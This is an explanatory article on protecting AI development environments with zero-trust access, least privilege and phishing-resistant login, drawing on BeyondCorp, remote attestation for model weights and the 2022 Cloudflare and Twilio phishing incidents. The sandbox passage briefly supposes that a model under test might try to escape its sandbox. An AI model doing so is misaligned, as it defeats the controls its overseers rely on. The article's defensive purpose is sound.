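# Zero-trust architecture, least-privilege access and phishing-resistant login as defences for AI development environments

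## What an AI development environment contains and how the three defences work

Zero-trust architecture, least-privilege access and phishing-resistant login limit what an intruder can do inside an organisation's computer systems. A zero-trust architecture checks every request against a policy and doesn't trust any request because of where it comes from. Least privilege means that a person, program or job has only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. Phishing-resistant login uses a proof of identity that works only on the genuine site, so a fake login page collects nothing an intruder could use.

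All three defences come from general computer security. They matter particularly to AI developers, who store model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, as files that anyone with a copy can run. Those files sit in large computing environments that many people, automated jobs and AI agents have to use every day. An intruder will probably start with one laptop or password rather than the weights, and the harm then depends on how far the intruder can get from there.

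### The parts of the environment

Few developers publicly describe their environments. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is one of the more detailed accounts, though names and layouts differ between companies.

Work starts on a researcher's laptop, which holds saved logins, access keys and unfinished code. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that some model weights are also still stored on researchers' own machines, and expected developers to confine them to data centres over time.

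Code goes from the laptop to a repository, the shared store where an organisation keeps every version of its programs. The most valuable thing an attacker could steal there is the company's method for training its models. Thiergart considers such algorithmic secrets even harder to protect than weights, because a secret can be a couple of lines long. Repositories also often contain passwords that someone pasted into a program and forgot.

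An automated build system picks up each change to the code, tests it and installs the result on other machines. It needs keys to those machines, which makes it an attractive target. OpenAI restricts who may create or start its infrastructure builds to protect the secrets they can use. Development environments often also have a package mirror, a local copy of public software libraries for machines without an internet connection. An intruder who can alter one library in the mirror gets their own code onto many machines, because every machine that installs the library then runs it. There is little reason to steal the mirror's contents, since the libraries are already public.

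The research cluster is the set of linked machines on which a company trains and tests models. It holds training data, half-finished models and a lot of computing power. Security staff call each program or job running on it a workload. Weight storage holds the models' weights, and OpenAI ranks unreleased weights above its other research assets. Weights need protection because they are expensive to make and also, according to Thiergart, because a thief can strip out the developer's safety training.

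Evaluation sandboxes are sealed-off areas in which a model under test can run code and use tools. An intruder, which here may be the model itself, would try to escape the sandbox. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which followed the intrusions of that July, committed the company to stronger isolation for workloads that run model-written code and for software that a model's output might compromise during processing. The last part of the environment is the servers that run finished models for customers, which must load the weights and accept requests from outside.

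### Why research pulls towards broad access

The access a research job needs is harder to specify in advance than that of a payroll program, which does the same thing every month. OpenAI describes its workloads as diverse and fast-changing, and accepts that it sometimes has to allow exceptions to its rules and compensate with other controls. Data sets and saved models are also too large to copy for every team, so teams read them from shared storage, and the easy way to run that storage is to let everybody read all of it.

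A large training run can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and nobody can log in again for each machine. The run therefore uses a service account, an identity for a program instead of a person. NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, states that a repeat login is not always viable for such accounts. It recommends checking other evidence instead, such as whether the machine is on a register of known machines and whether the request fits the usual pattern. Teams can be tempted to use one service account for many jobs and give it every permission any of those jobs has ever needed.

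Standing access, which is permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it, builds up. OpenAI was worried about its staff's dependence on broad, generic roles, so it set GPT-4 to suggest narrower ones. Thiergart argues that compartmentalising access as strictly as secret US government programmes do would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount. That is plausible, but there are many options between that extreme and one account that can read everything.

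### Lateral movement on a small access graph

In lateral movement, an intruder moves from the first compromised account or machine to others in the same organisation. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), the NIST publication that defines zero trust, describes this as one of the biggest security challenges for US federal agencies. These agencies traditionally checked a user once, at the edge of the network, and then gave access to a broad collection of resources.

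An access graph shows how separate permissions can combine into a route through the environment. Each of the environment's eight parts is a point, and an arrow runs from one part to another wherever control of the first gives a way into the second. The graph below is invented and far smaller than a real one, but none of its nine arrows represents an unusual kind of access.

| Whoever controls | can get into | because |
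|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Code repository | the researcher may submit changes |
| Laptop | Research cluster | the researcher may start jobs |
| Code repository | Build system | changes go to the build machines without a second person's approval |
| Build system | Package mirror | it publishes the company's own packages there |
| Build system | Model servers | it installs their software |
| Package mirror | Research cluster | jobs install packages from it |
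| Research cluster | Weight storage | all jobs share one service account that can read every model |
| Research cluster | Evaluation sandbox | jobs start and stop the tests |
| Model servers | Weight storage | they load the models they run |

A thief who takes the laptop while its owner is still logged in can enter the repository and the cluster directly. From the cluster, the thief can reach the sandbox and the weight storage, which is two steps from the laptop. From the repository, the thief can reach the build system, and from there the package mirror and the model servers. The thief can therefore reach all seven other parts of the environment.

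The security team now removes the permission that lets every cluster job read every model, so a training job can still save its own work but can't read anyone else's. The number of components the thief can reach stays the same, because the weights are still accessible through the repository, the build system and a model server. That route takes four steps instead of two, which only gives the defenders more chances to notice. If the team leaves the cluster alone and instead requires a second person to approve each change before it reaches the build system, the count falls to four (the repository, cluster, sandbox and weights). If the team does both, the count falls to three and the thief can't reach the weights, assuming that the second person actually reads the changes.

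*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) calls everything that a user or program can directly access at a given moment its "domain". The laptop's domain contained the cluster and the repository before the team's changes, and it still does. An administrator who reviewed the researcher's permissions one by one would have seen nothing alarming, because the danger came from what the cluster and the repository could themselves access.

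Saltzer and Schroeder also saw that permissions to change permissions matter. They wrote that finding out whether a user named O'Hara can read a file requires checking whether O'Hara may alter the list of permitted readers, then whether O'Hara may alter who can alter that list, and so on. The small graph omits these permissions. It also omits software flaws, which add unintended arrows. Counting the parts treats them all alike, although one of the three that remain is a repository full of training methods.

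### Authentication, authorisation and the three defences

Every access decision involves two separate checks. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorisation determines whether that person or program may have what it requests. The thief with the open laptop gets past authentication because the owner is still logged in. The cluster's shared account is a failure of authorisation, because the storage system identifies the account correctly but its rules give that account access to every model.

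Zero trust is a doctrine about when to make these checks. John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined the term. Rose and colleagues define it as a set of ideas for making accurate, least-privilege decisions on each request, on a network that the defenders regard as already compromised. They compare the older arrangement to an airport, where passengers pass one checkpoint and are then all trusted equally in the boarding area. Zero trust reduces this shared trust by moving the check as close as possible to each resource, so that permission to use one resource does not carry over to the next. Saltzer and Schroeder had already called for systems to check every access to every object, which they termed "complete mediation", so the newer part is the assumption that the intruder is inside.

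No single product delivers this. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to build 19 example systems from commercial technology. The 2020 publication was not written with AI companies in mind, and it does not mention model artifacts or the origin of training data. To try to fill this gap, *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026) proposes separate layers of checks for data, the supply of models, the pipeline and the running model.

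Least privilege limits permissions to those needed for the work. Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to programs as well as people, which matters in a cluster where most requests come from jobs. Their main argument was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. A companion principle denies access unless it has been explicitly granted. Mistakes then tend to lock out people who should have access, and they complain. If the system instead allows access unless it is banned, a mistake lets in someone who should be kept out, and nobody may notice for years.

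Multi-factor authentication (MFA) is login that requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a device. It is phishing-resistant when cryptography ties the proof to the genuine site. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's rules for login, requires that the method keep secrets and usable responses from an impostor without relying on the user's vigilance. Training people to spot fake pages therefore does not qualify. Neither does any code that a person types in, because typing does not tie the code to one session, so an impostor can pass it to the real site. NIST gives WebAuthn, the standard behind most security keys, as an example of a qualifying method. The device picks its secret according to the site's verified name, so a site with a look-alike name receives nothing valid.

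### Which step each defence blocks

Eight points allow 56 possible arrows, since each can point at seven others, but the table has only nine. On a network that trusts anyone already inside, the other 47 also exist in effect, whatever the written permissions, and the thief can get from the laptop to any other part in a single step. Zero trust closes those 47. It leaves the nine in the table because somebody with authority approved them, so a company that checks every request but removes no permissions still has a count of seven.

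Least privilege applies to the nine. A company that removes the two permissions on paper but still trusts everyone inside its network also has a count of seven, because no check enforces the change. Only combining least privilege with zero trust brings the count down to three. In practice the two overlap more than this arithmetic suggests. Rose and colleagues include least privilege in their definition of zero trust, and they want the system to check the device as well as the user, so it could refuse the laptop altogether once the owner reports the theft.

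Phishing-resistant MFA acts at login, before the first arrow. An intruder who doesn't have the researcher's laptop might set up a fake login page instead. If the researcher enters a password and a code there, the intruder can log in as the researcher and reach whatever the laptop could reach, whether that is seven parts or three. Phishing-resistant login blocks this route, so the intruder reaches none of them. It does nothing against a thief with the stolen laptop until the session ends and the thief has to log in again.

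Trimming permissions cannot make up for a weak login, because somebody must be able to reach the weights, and an attacker who tricks that person with a fake login page gets the same access. Broad permissions remain a risk even with a strong login because, as SecurityWeek observed of zero trust and insiders, a person with valid credentials can still reach everything those credentials allow.

### Bearer and bound credentials

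After a user logs in, the system issues a token, a piece of data that the laptop or job attaches to later requests so that the user doesn't have to present a security key each time. NIST's draft guide lists three common types. Identity tokens carry facts about the user, access tokens give access to particular resources, and refresh tokens are used to get replacements when the others expire. A token is in effect the stored result of an earlier check, and Saltzer and Schroeder warned designers to be sceptical of storing such results for speed. The NIST draft describes a version of this problem in many large systems, which accept a signed token without consulting a central server. This helps them handle heavy traffic but makes the token harder to cancel.

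Most tokens are bearer credentials: they work for anyone who holds a copy. A bound credential works only from a particular device or workload, so a copy is useless elsewhere. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, an internet standard of 2023, set out one way to do the binding:

1. The user's program creates a pair of matching keys and keeps the private one to itself.
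2. It signs its request for a token, and the issuing server ties the token to the public key.
3. With every later request it sends a fresh signature that covers the type and address of the request, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token.
4. The receiving server compares the signature with the public key and refuses the request if anything fails to match.

If the private key cannot leave the device, a bound token is useless to someone who finds it in a log file. A laptop thief, however, has both the key and the token. Hostile code inside the user's own program poses a similar problem because it can sign anything with the key. Fett and colleagues say there is most likely no feasible defence at that level except keeping the code out. Binding therefore forces an intruder to keep working from the compromised machine, which helps defenders because they can monitor or disconnect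 it.

Strong login does not protect against stolen or forged tokens. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the security-key standards, says its technology can effectively eliminate phishing during login, but it recommends additional measures against the theft of bearer tokens. Forged tokens are worse than stolen ones because anyone who obtains the signing key can create a token for any user. In the SolarWinds compromise, which came to light in December 2020, the attackers bypassed MFA by forging statements of identity, according to NIST's draft.

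### Neighbouring measures

A virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted tunnel from a remote laptop to a company's internal network. It stops outsiders from reading the traffic and usually requires its own login. Traditionally, the company also trusts a laptop connected this way as much as any device inside the network, which is a problem when the VPN is the only check. A VPN can be combined with zero-trust controls. OpenAI's 2024 design used a VPN to reach the research environment and then applied separate permissions to workloads there.

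Firewalls allow or block connections, mostly by address. Rose and colleagues write that firewalls at the edge of a network help block attackers from the internet, but are less useful against attacks from within and cannot protect remote workers or cloud services outside the edge. Firewalls between internal parts are one means of segmentation, which divides a network or cluster so that each part can reach only the parts it needs. Firewalls can also provide egress control, which limits the outside destinations a system may contact and how much data may leave. OpenAI's design denied outbound connections by default, with a short list of exceptions. Such rules remove arrows from the graph, but a rule about addresses applies equally to everyone who uses a permitted address.

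Encrypting stored data protects it if someone steals the disk. It would not have stopped the laptop thief, because a storage system normally decrypts files for any account with permission to read them, and the cluster's shared account had that permission. Weights must also be in usable form while a model runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*, OpenAI believes that models have to be online to be useful, and that this exposes them to attack.

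People easily mistake ordinary MFA for phishing-resistant login. *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, ranks the common methods. Security keys, similar cryptographic logins and smart cards rank highest. Next are app codes and app prompts that make the user copy a number, which an attacker can still get past with a fake site. Plain approve-or-deny prompts rank lower because an intruder can keep sending them until a tired user approves one. Codes sent by text message or voice call rank last because they are vulnerable to both fake sites and attacks on the phone network. NIST's 2025 rules classify codes sent over the telephone network as restricted, so an organisation that uses them must offer an alternative and plan for their withdrawal. CISA still prefers any MFA to none. For organisations that cannot convert everyone at once, it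 suggests including help-desk staff and system administrators among the first to switch.

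## Google after the 2009 intrusion: checking every request instead of trusting the network

Operation Aurora was a 2009 intrusion into Google and other companies. Google disclosed it in January 2010 and said the intruders had stolen some of its intellectual property. The company later redesigned how its staff reach internal systems, in a programme it named BeyondCorp. Google gave the Aurora attacks as an example of what prompted the work, according to *Moving Beyond the Perimeter*, an e-book from Duo, which sells login security.

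Google decided to stop relying on a privileged network and to move its internal applications onto the internet. *BeyondCorp* (Ward, 2014) gives the weaknesses of firewalls at the network's edge as the general reason. The applications' new location gave them no protection, so Google had to check everyone who tried to use them.

### One request, step by step

When a Google engineer in a hotel opens an internal bug tracker on a company laptop, much of the checking has already happened. *BeyondCorp* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes an inventory that gathers records about every known device from more than 15 sources, with about three million changes a day. Software reports some of these facts, such as the laptop's security patches and the result of its last scan, while IT staff enter others by hand, such as its owner's name.

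A program called the Trust Inferer compares the records and gives the laptop a trust tier, which limits what it may reach. For a high tier, Google might require an encrypted disk, recent patches, working management software and no contradictions between the records. A laptop that lacks minor patches drops to an intermediate tier, and one that lacks a critical patch may reach only the services that can repair it. Google can cut off a stolen laptop.

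Cittadini, Spear and colleagues (2016), in *BeyondCorp Part III*, explain what happens once the engineer makes the request:

1. The bug tracker's web address leads to the access proxy, a gateway in front of Google's internal applications. It does so from the hotel and from the office alike.
2. The laptop presents a certificate, which identifies the device, and proves that it holds the matching private key. If a security chip stores that key, nobody can copy it to another machine.
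3. The engineer logs in through the identity provider, the central service that verifies staff accounts.
4. The proxy consults the Access Control Engine, which weighs the user, the laptop's tier and the company's rules and returns a yes or a no.
5. After a yes, the proxy removes the engineer's login credential and forwards the request over an encrypted channel on which the proxy and the bug tracker authenticate each other.
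6. The proxy logs the user, the device and the details that investigators would need to reconstruct the decision.

Removing the credential restricts lateral movement. For example, an intruder who takes over the bug tracker can't collect its users' credentials and send them back through the proxy to open other applications.

The certificate doesn't grant access by itself. If somebody installs it on a second machine, the inventory shows two devices with one certificate, and the Trust Inferer lowers their tier. The Access Control Engine handles broad rules well, such as a ban on submitting source code from low-tier devices, but the application usually has to decide whether a particular engineer may edit a particular bug. A company could therefore install such a proxy and still give everyone far too much access inside each application.

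A central engine lets defenders change the rules for everyone at once. When Google learned of a flaw in plugins shipped with its Chrome browser, it wrote a rule that sent outdated browsers to an update page, and the rule took effect across the company within 30 minutes. A change to one device's tier usually reaches the gateways in under a second, according to Osborn and colleagues, but the inventory has to poll some sources for updates, which can add several minutes. The laptop thief from the earlier example would have at least until the owner notices the theft and the change reaches the gateways.

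Four years after these papers, Rose and colleagues gave general names to the parts of such a system. The policy engine decides whether to grant access. The policy administrator carries out the decision by ordering a connection to open or close. The policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource and allows or blocks the traffic. Google's components correspond roughly to these roles, as follows.

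| Step | Google's component | NIST's term |
|---|---|---|
| Record the laptop's condition | Device inventory | Data source for the policy engine |
| Set the trust tier | Trust Inferer | Part of the policy engine |
| Verify the user | Identity provider | Data source for the policy engine |
| Decide | Access Control Engine | Policy engine |
| Open or refuse the connection | Access proxy | Policy administrator and policy enforcement point |
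| Log the request | Access proxy | Data source for later decisions and investigations |

The policy administrator fits least well, because Google has no separate component for that job. The closest is probably the server that admits laptops to the office network. It reads the laptop's certificate and tells the network equipment which zone to place it in.

### Migration time, exceptions and cost

*Migrating to BeyondCorp* (Peck, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google took years to deploy the certificate check on its office network, and several more before the trust tiers could determine a laptop's network zone. Google built a new zone with no direct access to servers and gradually moved laptops into it. It chose this over tightening the old network one application at a time, which would have been harder to coordinate and more likely to disrupt people's work.

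Google put a simulator on staff computers that logged every connection the new zone would have blocked, and staff whose work produced no log entries could move to the zone. Once Google had put its browser-based applications behind the access proxy, an automatic process moved more than half of the fleet within a year. Google later made the move the default, site by site, and exempted people whose jobs depended on software that still didn't work in the new zone.

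There were many such programs. Computer-aided design tools relied on shared network drives whose protocol lacked the encryption and authentication Google wanted, and some purchased software expected a direct connection to its server. For the hard cases, Google built encrypted tunnels that led only to the servers and ports an application needed. Every exception had to have an owner and an expiry date, and software enforced both requirements. Google opened temporary gaps in the new zone for a few essential services, but only if the service's team had a concrete plan to close them.

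Getting good data proved as hard as building good software. Before BeyondCorp, Google audited its whole fleet to make sure the inventory was accurate (Google, 2019). Errors still occurred when a supplier mistyped a serial number or a technician moved a part between laptops, and Osborn and colleagues warn that a tiny fraction of mismatched records can lock out hundreds or thousands of employees. Google also had to redefine its job classifications to work out which roles needed source code or customer records, according to eWeek's *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls*. It started with four tiers, and that number caused trouble because employees couldn't work out which tier to choose (Google, 2019).

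*BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google's proxy refused about 12 million requests a day for web traffic alone, and that even an experienced engineer could need several minutes to explain one refusal. Google built a portal that tells employees why the proxy refused them and how to fix the problem. The portal hides some details from less trusted users and devices, because the explanations would also help an intruder.

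Google also used the migration to remove standing access to its old VPN. If an employee went 45 days without using the VPN for anything BeyondCorp couldn't provide, an automatic email warned that their access would expire in 30 days. The access then expired unless the employee used a service that needed the VPN.

Peck and colleagues write that, by rough estimates, the productivity gained from easier remote work easily outweighs the cost of implementation, but they publish neither the calculation nor a cost in money. They do report that BeyondCorp's share of the issues reaching technical support fell from 0.8% to 0.3%, and that it caused 30% fewer support issues than similar internal changes. Other organisations may have a harder time. Google had long preferred applications that run in a browser, which are the easiest kind to put behind a proxy, and it had engineers to write the rest. Much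 of the traffic in a research cluster doesn't involve browsers.

### BeyondProd: extending the checks to programs

BeyondCorp covers people and their devices. Google applies similar checks to programs in an architecture called BeyondProd, which Google Cloud described in a document last updated in May 2024. Google's applications consist of many small services that run in packages called containers. A scheduler called Borg starts several billion containers every week. Since a service may move to a different machine, its network address does not reliably identify it.

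Each Google service has its own cryptographic identity. When one service contacts another, each verifies the other's identity, and the receiver checks whether the caller is allowed to have the data it requests. For personal data, the storage system also requires a short-lived ticket from a central login service that identifies the user who made the request. An intruder who takes over the calling service could misuse the tickets that pass through it, but couldn't read every user's data with the service's identity alone.

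Something similar would help with the shared service account in the small access graph, which let any cluster job read every model. Weight storage could check which researcher started the job and deny access to models outside that person's project. Training runs that last for weeks would need a way to renew a short-lived ticket without a person present.

BeyondProd also restricts which code may run. A second engineer must review a change before it enters Google's repository, and a dedicated build system then builds the program and signs a record of how it did so. Before the program starts, a check called Binary Authorization for Borg verifies that record. This is a stricter version of the second-person approval that reduced the number of parts the laptop thief could reach from seven to four. Google (2019) wrote that the check had reduced insider risk but gave no figures. The check can't catch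 problems the reviewer misses, and Google relies on extra isolation for code from outside the company. Researchers who rewrite an experiment ten times a day would struggle to work with a review before every run, so an AI developer might have to require it only for jobs that access valuable model weights.

Google also checks its machines. Each server holds an encrypted credential that it can use only after a separate system has confirmed that it started with approved software. Workloads then receive their own credentials through that server. Google Cloud's *Mapping BeyondProd security principles to the blueprint* recommends a similar arrangement to customers so that they don't have to store any keys.

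### Releasing the key to a model's weights

An AI developer can use the same principle to protect weights. In this invented example, a company keeps one model's weights in encrypted form and runs the model on 40 servers. A key service on separate machines holds the key that decrypts the weights. A server that wants the key has to go through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. As the server starts, its security chip records a fingerprint of each piece of software before that software runs, from the firmware to the program that serves the model.
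2. The server asks for the key, and the key service replies with a random number that it has never used before.
3. The server creates a temporary pair of keys. Its chip signs a statement containing the software fingerprints, the random number and the temporary public key.
4. The key service checks that the chip belongs to one of the 40 servers, that the fingerprints are on a list of approved software, and that the number is the one it just sent. It also checks that this server is meant to run this model.
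5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, sends it and logs the release. The server decrypts the weights into its memory.

This arrangement, unlike ordinary disk encryption, keeps the key away from the storage system, so the cluster's shared account gets only encrypted files. A thief who copies a server's access token to a laptop fails at step 4 because the laptop doesn't have a registered chip. An administrator who installs an altered serving program also fails there, because the alteration changes the program's fingerprint. Someone who replays yesterday's statement fails at the same step because it contains the wrong number.

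The check protects the weights much less once the server has the key. The fingerprints record what the server loaded, so they stay the same if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the approved program. The intruder can then read the weights from memory as easily as the program can. Some processors encrypt memory, which helps against a person with physical access or control of the surrounding system, but not against an intruder inside the program. Training and evaluation jobs also need the weights, so if a company applies the check only to its 40 servers, an intruder could still reach the weights through the research cluster.

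Whether the longer route through the repository, the build system and a model server succeeds depends on how the company maintains its list of approved software. If the build system adds every new program automatically, malicious code submitted from the stolen laptop is approved and receives the key. The attacker can then steal the weights even though attestation is working correctly. To prevent this, the company must have someone other than the author read the code before its fingerprint is added to the list.

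### The policy engine and identity provider as targets

Anyone who can edit the approved list can obtain the weights without breaking any encryption. The same is true of anyone who can edit a policy engine's rules, and Rose and colleagues list subversion of the decision process among the threats to zero trust. In the small access graph, the policy engine would be a ninth point with an arrow to each of the other eight. If the stolen laptop's owner could change the rules, the thief could again reach everything, however carefully the company had limited its other permissions.

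The identity provider is nearly as valuable, because an intruder who controls it can log in as any employee, though in a design like Google's the intruder would still need a trusted device. Cittadini and colleagues point to a similar safeguard for certificates. An intruder who steals the key that Google uses to issue certificates can create new ones, but the proxy won't accept a new certificate until the inventory lists the device, so the intruder would have to corrupt two systems. An intruder who controls the policy engine wouldn't need to corrupt either of them.

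Google divides responsibility for the security policy, the device inventory and the engine among three teams. A very small group of maintainers can restore an earlier state of the inventory by replaying its log, and can repair the access proxy without going through it. Without this separate route, a serious fault could lock out the people who have to fix it, but the route needs close protection because it bypasses the normal checks.

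An honest mistake in an access rule can do as much damage as an attack. Google lets the teams that run applications write some of their own access rules, since one central team couldn't keep up. Cittadini and colleagues accept that some faulty rules will get past the automatic tests and open access too widely, so they rely on engineers being able to reverse a change quickly.

### How organisations build these systems now

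Google wrote most of BeyondCorp itself and could give it one decision engine, but most organisations combine products from several companies. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST built this way. The first six started from the software that companies already use to manage accounts and check devices, and the later of these six added cloud services. The other 13 used additional methods, such as gateways that open a channel to one approved resource, or small network segments around individual servers.

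Two of the earliest systems checked the user and the laptop repeatedly and ended the session if either failed. Neither checked the server that held the data, so a compromised server would have kept receiving requests. Products also often failed to share information. In one system, a network tool could receive notice from Microsoft's device manager that a laptop did not comply with the rules, but it could not report problems it found itself.

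Systems with several policy engines had a related weakness. Their rules were scattered among the engines, which made the overall policy hard to understand, and the engines didn't normally share warnings. One engine might flag a laptop as out of compliance while another, without that information, continued to accept it. An intruder on that laptop could keep moving through whatever the second engine protected. Borchert and colleagues advise organisations to choose components that can work together, which in practice may mean buying more of them from one company.

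Their project covered conventional office computing. One of its eight test scenarios deals with requests between services, but a developer would have to work out how to apply the results to a large research cluster. They list obstacles similar to those Google faced: many organisations lack a proper inventory of their systems, clear definitions of staff roles, or a record of which programs communicate with each other.

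### Whether "zero trust" is only a marketing label

Critics who dismiss "zero trust" as a phrase for selling security products have a point. Borchert and colleagues themselves describe it as a set of concepts and principles, not technical specifications that a system can comply with. Sellers can put the label on almost anything, and buyers can't prove them wrong. The name is also inaccurate, since every design in this section trusts its policy engine, its inventory and the makers of its security chips.

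The label is untestable, but a security team can test several of the properties that it's supposed to stand for.

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Being on the office network grants nothing | Plug in an unregistered laptop and try to open internal applications |
| A copied credential is useless | Move a certificate or token to another machine and try to use it |
| A stolen device loses access | Report a laptop stolen and time how long its open sessions last |
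| Only reviewed code runs | Try to start a program that skipped the review |
| Exceptions end | Look for exceptions without an owner or an expiry date |

NIST's laboratory automated similar tests with a commercial tool that simulates attacks. A company that fails the first test doesn't have zero trust in any useful sense, regardless of which products it has bought.

Other properties can't be tested. No team can prove that it has found every route into a system, and Google's traffic analysis found services still running after they had supposedly been shut down. Scans and patch records can reveal known problems on a laptop but can't prove that it's clean. It takes human judgement to notice that a regularly used permission is broader than the job requires. The checks also can't reveal what a properly authenticated employee intends to do with the data, as Google later learned from a theft by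 one of its engineers.

It is also hard to know how much BeyondCorp would have limited the Aurora intruders. Osborn and colleagues believe it has substantially improved Google's security, and the design gives good reasons to agree. But the figures Google published with it cover laptops moved, requests refused and support calls, and none measures how far an intruder could get before and after the change.

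## Cloudflare and Twilio in 2022: the same phishing attack with and without security keys

In the summer of 2022, attackers sent employees of many technology companies text messages with links to fake login pages. Two of the targets were Cloudflare, which runs a network that delivers and protects websites, and Twilio, whose software lets businesses send texts and make calls. Staff at both companies typed their passwords into the fake pages. The attackers got into Twilio's internal systems but not into Cloudflare's, where every login also required a security key, a small device that proves its owner's identity cryptographically.

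Both companies published reports on what happened, so the incidents can be compared. The reports also record real attackers encountering the defence, which Google's figures for BeyondCorp do not.

### Two incidents in the same weeks

The messages reached Cloudflare at about 22:50 UTC on 20 July. Cloudflare (2022) reports that at least 76 employees received one in less than a minute, and that some of their relatives were also sent messages. The link led to a copy of the login page of Okta, Cloudflare's identity provider. The attackers had registered the page's domain less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it.

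Three employees entered their usernames and passwords on the phishing page, which immediately forwarded these to the attackers. The page was also built to ask for a six-digit login code, but Cloudflare's staff didn't use such codes. The attackers tried the stolen passwords on the real login page. Cloudflare could tell from its logs that the passwords were correct and that the attempts failed because the attackers didn't have a security key.

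Cloudflare employees started reporting the messages within about a minute, and by 22:52 the security team had confirmed that company devices could no longer open the phishing page. The hosting provider took the page down at 23:26, and Cloudflare reset the leaked passwords at 23:37, about 47 minutes after the first messages. If staff had logged in with codes, this response would probably have come too late to keep the attackers out, because attackers can forward and use a code within seconds of someone typing it.

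The fake page had another stage that downloaded software for controlling the visitor's computer remotely, but none of the employees got that far. Cloudflare believes the security software on its laptops would have blocked the installation, though this was never tested. A security key would have been little help at that point, just as it would be little help against the thief with the logged-in laptop.

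Twilio's employees began receiving similar messages in mid-July. According to Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022), the attackers sent hundreds of texts to current and former staff, posing as the IT department and warning of expired passwords or changed schedules. Some employees (Twilio doesn't give a number) entered their login details on fake Okta pages. The attackers used those details to get into internal administrative tools, which gave them access to customer data.

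Twilio learned of the intrusion on 4 August and last saw unauthorised activity on 9 August. Its count of affected customers rose from about 125 in an early update to a final 209, out of more than 270,000. It found no evidence that the attackers had obtained customers' passwords, tokens or API keys.

That is a small share of Twilio's customers, but the intrusion also weakened logins at other organisations. Twilio owns Authy, an app that generates login codes, and the attackers added their own devices to 93 users' accounts. Okta relied on Twilio to deliver some of its customers' login codes by text. According to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*, Twilio told Okta that the intruders had accessed unspecified data relevant to it, and Okta began routing its text messages through another provider.

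Twilio thinks the same attackers were likely responsible for an earlier breach on 29 June, when somebody talked an employee into giving up login details over the phone. Twilio removed the intruder within 12 hours. After the second incident, it gave all employees security keys, which make logins harder to steal. It also added controls inside its VPN, removed some functions from its administrative tools and made applications renew their login tokens more often. Most of these other changes limit what an attacker can do with a stolen login.

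### How far the comparison holds

The companies differed in more than their use of security keys. Twilio had more than 5,000 employees in 17 countries, according to Security Affairs, and its attackers used several fake addresses and switched phone carriers and hosting companies after each takedown. They therefore had many more chances than the people who texted 76 Cloudflare employees in one burst. Twilio also doesn't say which second login factor its staff used at the time, but it says the attack resembled a wider campaign in which, according to outside researchers, the attackers collected one-time codes along with passwords.

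Cloudflare had also rebuilt its internal access much as Google had. Its applications used to sit behind a VPN, and few of them required a further check once an employee was connected. Cloudflare then moved them behind an access proxy that identifies who is making each request and which groups that person belongs to. An intruder who had logged in as one of the three employees would therefore have reached only what that employee could reach. A similar proxy might have reduced the damage at Twilio even without security keys.

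The claim that the keys kept the attackers out is better supported, because it doesn't depend on the comparison. The attackers used three correct passwords but couldn't pass the security key check. Cloudflare's praise for its other products deserves more caution, because Cloudflare sells them and the attackers never got far enough to test most of them.

An optional security key gives little protection to someone who can be persuaded to log in another way. Cloudflare handed out keys at a company event in late 2018, but staff could still use codes from an app because some applications didn't work with the keys. It first required a key for a single service on 29 July 2020, and use of the keys rose sharply over the next two months. It made them compulsory for every login in February 2021, after employees reported phone calls from somebody pretending to be the IT department. If the text messages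 had arrived in 2019, the three employees would have had keys but could still have typed a code into the fake page.

By 2022 more than 600 internal sites at Cloudflare required a key. The company extended the rule to SSH, the command-line connection engineers use to work on servers, by sending those connections through the same proxy. An AI developer would need to do the same, since researchers often reach a cluster through a terminal rather than a web page. Cloudflare's only exception was for employees who lost their keys, who could log in another way after an offline recovery process.

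### How a security key ties a login to the real site

FIDO2 is the set of standards behind current security keys. One, WebAuthn, governs the exchange between the website and the browser, and another governs the exchange between the browser and the security key. An earlier version, U2F, came out of work at Google, which *Security Keys*, by Lang, Czeskis and colleagues, describes in detail. The main steps have not changed since then. In the steps below, "the device" means the security key, to avoid confusion with cryptographic keys.

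An employee registers the device once with each site:

1. The site sends the browser a random number, known as the challenge.
2. The browser passes a fingerprint of the challenge to the device, together with the address of the site.
3. The employee touches the device, which creates a new pair of matching keys for that address alone. The private key stays under the device's control.
4. The device returns the public key and a label, called a key handle, that lets it find the private key again. It signs the reply and attaches a certificate that identifies the batch it came from.
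5. The site verifies the signature and stores the public key and the label with the employee's account.

Using a separate key pair for each site protects privacy, because two sites can't compare their records to find a user they have in common. The certificate covers a whole batch of devices for the same reason, but it still lets a company refuse device models it doesn't trust.

At each later login, the private key produces a fresh signature:

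1. The site sends a new challenge and the label it stored.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to. The web page has no say in this.
3. The device looks up the label and refuses to continue if it belongs to a different address.
4. The employee touches the device. It signs the challenge, the address, a note that somebody touched it and a running count of its signatures.
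5. The site checks the signature against the stored public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the count has gone up. A count that falls suggests that somebody has cloned the device.

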